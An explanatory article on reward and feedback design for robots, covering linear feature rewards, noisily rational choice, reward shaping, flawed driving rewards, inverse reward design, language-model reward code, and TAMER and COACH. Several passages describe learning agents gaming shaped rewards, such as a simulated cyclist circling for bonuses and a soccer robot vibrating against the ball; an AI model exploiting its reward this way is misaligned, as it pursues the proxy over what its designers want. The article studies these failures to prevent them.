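# Reward and feedback signal design for robots that learn from implicit and explicit human feedback

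## How a person's signal becomes a robot's reward

In reward learning, a robot works out what people want from what they do and say. The robot has a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and it chooses its movements to maximise the total. An engineer can write this function by hand, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it is hard to write one that always leads to the desired behaviour. Researchers therefore also infer the function from people's button presses, comparisons, demonstrations, pushes on the robot's arm, instructions, frowns, and the way they go about their own work.

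### States, actions and return

A robot arm carrying a mug of coffee to a person at a desk might go straight across, close to an open laptop, or swing wide around it. Versions of this scene recur in the research. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes an arm that brings a mug down from a cabinet while someone sits nearby, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a simulated arm that moves a cup past a laptop and a person.

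The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, which Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, set out compactly. The state is the situation at one moment: here, the positions and speeds of the arm's joints and the places of the mug, the laptop and the person. An action is what the robot does next, such as the turning force it applies at each joint. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing, which gives the probability of each action in each state. When the robot follows its policy from a starting state, the result is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from the cabinet to the desk. The reward function yields a number at every step, and the return is the sum of those numbers:

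$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) makes later rewards count less. The robot looks for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average return over many random runs. For short tasks of fixed length, such as carrying a mug, robotics papers often drop the discount and add up the rewards.

The reward hypothesis is the assumption that one number, summed over time, can express what somebody wants. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) defines it precisely as the claim that, for some choice of rewards and discounts, a designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the first has the higher expected sum at every time horizon beyond some point.

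### Features and weights

A robot could not learn a separate number for every possible position of its arm from a few human signals. Much of the work on robot arms therefore assumes a linear reward. The designer picks a handful of features, which are measurable properties of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \phi(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + w_3\phi_3(\xi)$$

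Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\phi$ its features and $w$ the reward weights, which set how much each feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the reward. In the mug example, the features are distance from the laptop, path length and mug tilt. The robot can measure all three, but only the person knows the weights.

Designers also have to choose how to measure each feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) computes the tilt of a cup as one minus the upward component of the gripper's direction, so an upright cup scores zero and a cup on its side scores one. Its feature for closeness to a person is zero outside a zone around them that extends three times as far in front as to the side. No weight on that feature can capture a preference for the arm to stay two metres away, because the feature has the same value at one metre as at two.

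The table gives invented figures for two paths across the desk. Distance and tilt are averages over the trajectory.

| | Direct path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop (units of 10 cm) | 2 | 4 |
| Path length (units of 10 cm) | 8 | 12 |
| Mug tilt (units of 5 degrees) | 1 | 2 |
| Reward with weights 3, −1, −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Reward with weights 1, −1, −1 | −7 | −10 |

Someone who worries about the laptop might have the weights 3, −1 and −1. The direct path then scores 3×2 − 8 − 1 = −3 and the detour scores 3×4 − 12 − 2 = −2, so the detour is better. If the weight on laptop distance is only 1, as it might be for someone who mostly wants their coffee, the direct path is better by three. Only the difference between the totals matters, not that they are negative. The two paths score equally when the weight is 2.5. If a robot already knows the other two weights and sees a person choose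 the detour, it learns that the person's weight on laptop distance is above 2.5, but not how far above.

### What the person wants, what the robot holds, what the robot does

A person's wishes, the robot's reward function and the robot's behaviour can all differ. Safety researchers at Google's DeepMind distinguished between the ideal specification (the wishes), the design specification (the blueprint, here the reward function) and the revealed specification (the behaviour), Analytics India Magazine reported. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits these terms to Ortega and Maini and calls the gap between the wishes and the blueprint "misspecification". *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the same gap with two functions, $r^*$ for the designer's real preferences and $\hat{r}$ for the proxy that the machine optimises.

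If the person's weights are 3, −1, −1 and the robot's are 1, −1, −1, the arm passes close to the laptop, as its reward function favours. But the arm can take the same unwanted path with the right weights. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that current learning algorithms aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, so a correct reward function may still fail to produce the desired behaviour. Training might stall on the direct path, worth −3, when a path worth −2 was available. The two failures look identical to someone at the desk, but better feedback about the laptop would fix only the one caused by wrong weights.

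The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose the person's true weight on laptop distance is 5 and the robot's is 3. Both weights favour the detour, so nobody sees anything wrong. If moving a lamp then lengthens the detour from 120 to 140 centimetres, the robot's total for the detour falls to −4, below the −3 of the direct path, and the arm moves towards the laptop. The person would still have wanted the detour, which totals 4 under their weight, against 1 for the direct path.

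*RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, defines the best reward function as the one whose policy scores highest. A learning algorithm produces the policy from an environment and the reward function, and a separate score measures how well the policy follows the designer's instruction. A weight of 3 passes this test perfectly on the first desk. Researchers who infer rewards usually also want weights close enough to the person's own to keep working when the furniture moves. Even a reward function written by an engineer can be treated as evidence to interpret, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes such functions as merely observations about what the designer actually wants.

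### Signals people mean to send and signals they do not

Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives to tell the robot something, such as a press on a "good job" button, a ranking or an instruction. Implicit feedback is information the robot can get from what a person does or shows without meaning to teach it. Candon (2025) makes roughly the same distinction in *Towards Better Robot Learners*, treating ratings, preferences and demonstrations as explicit and non-verbal behaviour as implicit. Cui and colleagues limit implicit feedback to evaluative reactions not aimed at explicit communication. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon gives the example of a person who takes an object from the robot and sets it aside. The person isn't trying to tell the robot anything, but the robot can infer that it handed over the wrong object for that moment. At the coffee desk, a person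 might similarly slide the laptop away as the mug approaches.

Implicit signals are appealing mainly because they require no extra effort from the person, but they are easier to misread than explicit ones. Someone who presses a button labelled "bad" is presumably judging the robot, but a frown may be a reaction to something else, such as an unpleasant email.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, classifies feedback separately by what the person is trying to do (evaluate, instruct, describe, or nothing in particular) and by whether they express it explicitly or implicitly. The survey describes explicit feedback as deliberate, but its formal definition depends on how much processing the feedback needs. Feedback is explicit if a robot can use it almost as it arrives, like the value of a slider, and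 implicit if a statistical model must first interpret it. Under that definition, a spoken "I was not satisfied with the behaviour" is implicit, although the speaker plainly meant it. Candon told AIhub that she was not sure where language belongs, because "good job, robot" in a sarcastic tone is not praise. Sorting by intention seems clearer, because it makes both remarks explicit and treats the difficulty of interpreting them as a separate matter.

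A push on a robot's arm is explicit feedback, but part of it may be accidental. Losey and colleagues argue that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing something wrong, but rarely change only what they meant to change. An arm with seven joints is awkward to move by hand, so a person who pushes it to move a mug away from a laptop may also tip the mug. A robot that treated every part of the push as intended would infer that the person prefers a tilted mug.

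Jeon and colleagues use "implicit" in another sense. They interpret nearly every kind of human behaviour as an implicit choice, where "implicit" refers to the unlisted options a person passed over, not to the person's intentions.

### The noisily rational choice model

To learn from a signal, the robot needs some assumption about how a person with given wishes would act. The simplest is that people always pick what is best for them. One choice would then rule out every reward function that ranks another option higher, and the first slip of attention would rule out the true one for good. Most methods use a more forgiving assumption, the noisily rational choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Under it, the probability that a person picks option $c$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ grows with the exponential of its reward:

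$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The rationality coefficient, $\beta$, measures how reliably a person's choices follow their reward. When $\beta$ is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they nearly always choose the best option. For two options with rewards 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 52.5% of the time at a $\beta$ of 0.1, 73% at 1 and 99.3% at 5. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so the same percentages hold for the laptop's worried owner, who compares −2 with −3. For the coffee drinker the difference is 3, so at a $\beta$ of 1 they choose the direct path about 95% of the time. Under this model, mistakes therefore happen mostly between options with similar rewards.

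The formula uses an exponential partly for convenience, but it can also be derived. Jeon and colleagues obtain it as the most spread-out (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person who on average settles for an option within a fixed margin of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists other justifications, including a model in which finding the best option takes energy, but argues that other accounts of noisy choice are equally plausible and that inferring people's values accurately will require richer ones. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) partly defend the formula in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They found that it still helped when people's errors were systematic rather than random, provided that $\beta$ came from data on those people.

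*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that the common version of the model omits $\beta$, which amounts to setting it to 1. Choices alone cannot determine $\beta$, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully. Ghosal and colleagues got around this with a calibration phase, in which they gave people a known reward function to act on, collected a few responses and fitted $\beta$ to them.

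In their simulations of navigation on a grid, the fitted $\beta$ clearly outperformed the default of 1 when the simulated person was very noisy. Overestimating $\beta$ did much more harm than underestimating it, because a robot that assumes too high a value treats an ordinary mistake as almost conclusive evidence that the person wants something else. If the true gap between two options is 1, a person picks the worse one 27% of the time at a $\beta$ of 1 but only 0.7% of the time at a $\beta$ of 5.

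Most methods still use a single constant $\beta$ for everything a person does. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard approach and instead varies $\beta$ from one answer to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be. Merker and colleagues use a separate $\beta$ for each feature. A person who guides the arm by hand may pay close attention to the distance from the laptop and forget about the tilt, so $\beta$ is high for distance and near zero for tilt. The robot should then trust the demonstration for distance and ignore it for tilt.

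### Bayes' rule

The choice model runs from wishes to behaviour, and the robot needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, the prior. When a signal arrives, it computes for each candidate how likely the person would have been to give that signal if the candidate described their wishes, and multiplies this likelihood by the prior. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a choice $c$ and a candidate $r$:

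$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\, P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\, P(r')}$$

The left-hand side, the posterior, becomes the prior for the next signal. With a linear reward, the candidates are sets of weights, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies the rule this way to all three kinds of feedback at once. The posterior can rarely be calculated exactly, because there are infinitely many sets of weights and, for a demonstration, a huge number of paths the person could have taken instead. Merker and colleagues draw random samples of weights from the posterior, while others keep only the most likely set.

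The rule can only distribute probability among the candidates it starts with. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot's arm down to keep cups close to the table, when the robot has no feature for height above the table. The posterior will still add up to 1, so the robot will attribute the push to some combination of laptop distance, path length and tilt.

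## Reward functions written by designers

A designer who writes a reward function by hand has to decide when to give reward. The simplest choice is to reward only success, with 1 when the mug reaches the desk and 0 at every other step. This kind of reward, called sparse, stays close to what the designer wants, but a robot that starts with random movements may never deliver the mug. Every attempt then scores 0, and the scores give no information about what to try next. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a success signal at the end can't show whether an action helped, changed nothing or undid earlier progress, and that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

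With a dense reward, the robot is rewarded during the task as well as at the end. Designers usually make a sparse reward dense by adding bonuses for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping.

Suppose a robot stands ten steps from its goal. It gets +1 for each step towards the goal, nothing for a step away, and +10 on arrival. Walking straight there earns 20. Stepping forwards and back for 100 steps earns 50, though the robot never arrives. (If the task ends after exactly 100 steps, the robot can earn 65 by pacing for 90 steps and then walking to the goal.) The designer rewarded forward steps without penalizing backward ones, so the robot can earn rewards repeatedly for covering the same ground.

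Researchers have seen this failure many times. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles to collect its bonus instead of heading for the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, so it "vibrates" against the ball and never tries to score. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained simulated agents to cross a small grid with a bonus that rewarded progress but did not penalize retreat. The agents failed to learn the task in all 20 runs.

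### Potential-based shaping

The standard repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For the walking robot, minus the number of steps left to the goal would do. The bonus for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$ is then

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

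where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses add up like this:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy and doesn't change which policy is best.

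The table shows the discounted returns of the walking robot at a $\gamma$ of 0.99.

| | Walk straight to the goal | Pace back and forth forever |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival reward only | 9.14 | 0 |
| With +1 for each step towards the goal | 18.70 | 50.25 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 19.14 | 10.00 |

The potential-based bonus adds exactly 10 to both columns. Loops still have some value, since the first round trip yields about 0.2. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that a loop earns no shaping reward, explaining that single steps in it may earn some but no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

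The theorem does not specify which potential to use, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. An especially good choice is the return that the best policy would get from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on a grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal. One used the straight-line distance to the goal and the other the length of the shortest walkable path. The path-based potential sped up learning, while the straight-line one made no detectable difference. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally for a humanoid robot. However, the potential-based terms were much less sensitive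 to changes of scale than ordinary bonuses, which made them easier to tune.

A robot can also come to harm while it is still learning. Final states, including the lava, must have zero potential. Halfway across the grid, the straight-line potential is about −0.5, so a step into the lava raises the potential to zero and gives a bonus of about +0.5, compared with +0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses still add up to the same total over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy. But a learner responds to single steps long before it has learned the totals, and in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments this potential more than doubled the number of early deaths in lava.

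Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as a learner without it that starts with the potential as its first estimate of how good each state is. This helps if the estimate is good, but otherwise the learner has to correct it through experience. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the benefit also depends on the learner's other starting estimates and on the task's own rewards, and recommends adding a suitable constant to the potential. The theorem takes the original reward as given, so if that reward favours the wrong behaviour, the shaped one will too.

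### What published driving rewards imply about crashes

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers. They propose eight sanity checks, four of which detect definite faults: reward shaping without a safety guarantee, ranking two trips differently than people do, the wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes that a learner can exploit. The other four detect warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete published description.

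Thirteen of the 19 papers used shaping. Their bonuses and penalties encouraged habits that usually, but not always, go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped rewards closely and found that none came with an explicit separation of the shaping from the true reward or a discussion of whether the shaping was safe.

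For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation scored the crash higher. In one of them, each metre of progress added 1 point and total collision damage subtracted 0.00002. They estimated that a crash halfway along a one-kilometre trip scored 501 and staying parked scored 0.

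The two remaining rewards ranked the parked car higher, so the researchers asked how much risk each would accept. They looked for the probability of success, $p$, at which the reward function is indifferent between parking and driving:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave −0.01 every 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1. Attempting to cross and waiting have the same average score when the probability of success, $p$, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so crashing once every 110 metres scores no worse on average than standing still.

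Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game and shouldn't count, and the calculations rest on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a gap that large. Making the intersection reward require 1,000 kilometres per crash would mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 90,000.

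With a penalty that large, a beginner that crashes often may correctly learn that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final reward still states the acceptable risk. Checking the reward also takes work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can verify by hand, in a domain as complex as driving, that a reward never encourages bad behaviour, and calls for automatic tests.

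### Tuning by trial and error

The research teams behind eight of the driving papers told Knox and colleagues that they had chosen terms and weights for the reward function, trained a policy, looked at the result and adjusted the reward until the driving seemed satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied the effects of this practice.

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and scores a point for each step it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

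The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score. They then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order. Agents trained on one reward function scored between 5,000 and 20,000 points over training with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. A designer who tunes a reward by watching one algorithm learn may therefore be fitting it to that algorithm.

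Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. A sparse reward would have worked, but 97% of them shaped it anyway. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the final reward functions encoded the task correctly, meaning that the best policy under them was the intended one. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

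Most of them made the mistake of ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a number to match, without considering how the numbers would add up. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collects 0.3 repeatedly, while walking to the food risks thirst on the way.

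Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could assess (15 of 22) overfitted their reward function to an algorithm. This is weaker evidence than the 53%, because it counts anyone who had earlier tried a reward function that clearly beat their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. With about four attempts each, participants had several chances to meet that criterion. The 53% doesn't depend on how well a learning algorithm happened to perform, because the researchers calculated the best policies directly. It comes from a single toy task, though one with only four numbers to set.

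### Inverse reward design

If designers write rewards that work in the cases they checked and fail elsewhere, a robot could read the written reward with that in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this inverse reward design. They assume that the designer had certain training environments in view and probably chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour there. In symbols:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

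Here $\tilde{w}$ stands for the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ for the weights the designer really wants, and $\tilde{M}$ for the training environment. $\tilde{\phi}$ holds the average features of the robot's behaviour when it follows the written weights in that environment. This is the noisily rational choice model again, with the designer choosing among reward functions instead of paths, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns it round:

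$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The term $\tilde{Z}(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Computing it exactly is far too slow, because the robot would have to work out how it would behave under each one, so the researchers approximate it. One of their approximations treats the written reward as if the designer had given $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training environment.

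Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer, Alice, wants it to be quick and to keep off the grass, and she tests her reward on maps that contain only those terrains. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it zero weight, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight through it.

Inverse reward design handles the zero differently. No behaviour on the training map touches lava, so the lava entry is zero in $\tilde{\phi}$ and in its counterpart for every other reward Alice might have written. The formula therefore multiplies the true weight on lava by zero, whatever that weight is, and Alice's reward leaves the robot's belief about lava unchanged.

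A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it if it maximises average reward. Suppose a shortcut takes 6 steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes 10. Each step scores −1, and the robot considers additional weights of −5, 0 and 5 on lava equally likely. On average the shortcut scores −6 and the detour −10, so the robot takes the shortcut. In the worst case the shortcut scores −16, while the detour still scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case among weights drawn from its posterior, so here it takes the detour.

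In their grid-world tests, robots that did this entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. It did less well when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, and the researchers suggest that it ask the designer instead.

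No human designers took part in these tests. In a later study by Booth and colleagues, many participants wrote rewards that were right for near corners and wrong for far ones, much as the method assumes. But 17% got even the easy layout wrong, usually because of a shared misunderstanding of how rewards add up. The formula treats a designer's errors as random noise, so it cannot detect a mistake that most designers make in the same direction.

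The robot also needs to know a lot about how the designer worked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the written reward, the set of rewards the designer chose from, and the behaviour each would produce in training as requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's task easier by having them write a separate reward for each training environment, instead of searching for one that works in all of them. The robot then combines these rewards as independent evidence about the same wishes.

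### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now help designers write reward functions. In the usual loop, a model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, which lists the quantities a reward can use, such as the position of a ball or the speed of a gripper. The model writes a reward function as a short program, and a learning algorithm uses it to train a policy in simulation. A person or an automated evaluator then scores the policy, and the model revises the reward function.

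Eureka and Text2Reward are early systems of this kind. In *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues describe both as built for clean instructions and a goal that stays fixed while several rounds of feedback improve the code. Eureka also assumes a known fitness function that scores the finished policy. Someone has to define this function for each task, so a person must still answer the hard question of what counts as success.

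ROSETTA lets a person change the robot's goal through successive remarks. The person watches a video of the robot arm and says whatever comes to mind, for example "no, get it to the center". One language model interprets the remark using images of the last attempt, the positions of the objects and the person's earlier remarks. If the person had already asked for the ball to start further back, the new goal keeps that request. The model then breaks the goal into stages, and a second model uses a checklist of good practice to write the reward code, then corrects errors in the code. The system trains policies on up to three variants of the code from each run. The person watches the resulting videos and picks a favourite, and their next remark applies to that one.

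Srivastava and colleagues report three separate checks over 116 requests in five simulated settings. Satisfaction was 86%, based on whether the person said the robot did what they asked. Roboticists who read the code found a 78% match with the request. The policy's success rate was 87%.

The success rate is the least informative of the three, because the generated reward itself defines success. When the researchers removed the step that interprets the person's remark, the success rate appeared to improve, because the model often left the old reward almost unchanged and the robot could easily learn a task the person no longer wanted. ROSETTA satisfied people more often than Eureka and Text2Reward on every type of request except corrections, the type those two were designed for. The comparison allowed each system only one round per request, which suits ROSETTA and prevents the older systems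 from making their usual revisions.

All of this happened in simulation, where a program can look up the exact position of every object. Zhang and colleagues consider the need for this access the main limit of reward programs, since a real kitchen doesn't provide those positions. Models that score video use camera images instead. Zhang and colleagues also note that a reward program is only as reliable as its code and the variables it can read, although an engineer can inspect both.

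Some newer work uses the model for only part of the reward design. The automated design system RDA still searches for a complete reward function, but *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps a sparse reward for reaching the goal and uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, only to help build the potential. By the shaping theorem, a poor potential can slow the robot's learning but can't change which policy is best. This holds even if the potential changes during training, so the system can keep improving it while the robot learns.

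## Button presses and ratings: what "good" and "bad" mean

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgement of what a robot just did, given with a button, a slider or a word. The person doesn't need to program the robot or be able to do the task. The robot usually receives a button press as +1 for "good" or −1 for "bad", and the designer has to decide what that number measures.

Suppose a robot arm can carry a mug past a laptop at a distance of 10, 20 or 30 centimetres. Its owner prefers 30, but the arm nearly always passes at 10. When it once passes at 20, the owner presses "good". The press could be interpreted in four ways, each of which would train the arm differently.

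| What the press counts as | What the arm learns to do |
|---|---|
| Reward that adds up over time | Pass the laptop at 20 cm as often as possible, circling back with the mug if it can |
| A verdict on this action | Pass at 20 cm and deliver the mug, unless another distance later scores higher |
| A label for the correct action | Pass at 20 cm and treat 10 and 30 cm as mistakes |
| Advantage: better than the arm's usual behaviour | Pass at 20 cm more often for now, with 30 cm still open |

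Advantage comes closest to what this owner meant, but another owner might mean something else. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses reward, correct-action labels and advantage, and points out that a designer can't know in advance which one a trainer will choose.

### TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat a press as a verdict. Their method is called TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It assumes that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead, so the robot doesn't need to add up future presses. It only has to predict how the trainer would respond to each action $a$ in the current state $s$, and take the action with the best prediction:

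$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s, a')$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the robot's model of the trainer's responses, which in these experiments was a weighted sum of features. On every time step the program runs through the same loop:

1. It adds up the presses since the last step. If there were none, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or left.
2. If there were some, it compares the total with the model's prediction and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.
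3. It predicts the response to every available action and takes the one with the highest score.

Knox and Stone found that the robot usually explored enough without random actions. If a trainer keeps punishing an action, its score eventually falls below that of another action, and the robot tries that one instead.

People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, so by the time they press, a fast robot has moved on to something else. TAMER therefore spreads each press over recent time steps. The designer chooses a probability density $f$ for the trainer's delay. A time step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it:

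$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

One of the test tasks was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program averages the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and updates the weights $w$ from the average:

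$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot \bar{\phi})\,\bar{\phi}, \qquad \bar{\phi} = \sum_i c_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $h$ is the total of the presses, $\phi_i$ holds the features of step $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris at less than one move per second. After two practice runs, their programs averaged 66 lines per game by the third game. The other learning programs cleared about five lines or none at that stage, though the best two passed 300,000 after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained TAMER on Mountain Car. Their cars beat a standard learner tuned for quick results, but a version tuned for longer training caught up after five attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the rest.

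Human presses therefore speed up early learning more than they improve final performance. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a later combination, TAMER+RL, which uses the presses for a fast start and an ordinary reward function for the long run. It also reports that TAMER on its own stops learning as environments get more complex. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to high-dimensional states, which take many numbers to describe.

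### COACH

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a robot improves, but hadn't tested it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. The researchers asked people online to train the dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. People rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

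The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. On the first two walks, it went straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a detour around them ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). On the third walk, every dog took the detour, so everyone judged the same first step.

| Dog's earlier walks | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
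| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step earned praise only from people who had seen the dog do worse. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that people's feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the robot takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if it follows the policy from the start. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the difference, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, as how much more value an action offers than the current policy.

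Suppose the mug's paths at 10, 20 and 30 centimetres are worth 0, 5 and 10. An arm that takes the 10-centimetre path 80% of the time and the 20-centimetre path otherwise earns 1 on average, so the 20-centimetre path's advantage over that average is 4. Once the arm takes the 30-centimetre path 80% of the time and the 20-centimetre path otherwise, the average is 9 and the 20-centimetre path's advantage is −4. An owner whose feedback follows the advantage therefore praises the arm for taking the 20-centimetre path early in training and scolds it for doing so later. Praise for a good action also fades as the action becomes a habit, which saves the owner effort.

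The dog study fits this account only partly. A dog that had always taken the detour was doing nothing new, so the advantage of its step was about zero, yet people rated it −18.3. Under this account, people whose dog had got worse should have given the harshest ratings, but their ratings didn't differ significantly from those for the unchanged dog. The study shows that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but advantage at best approximates that dependence.

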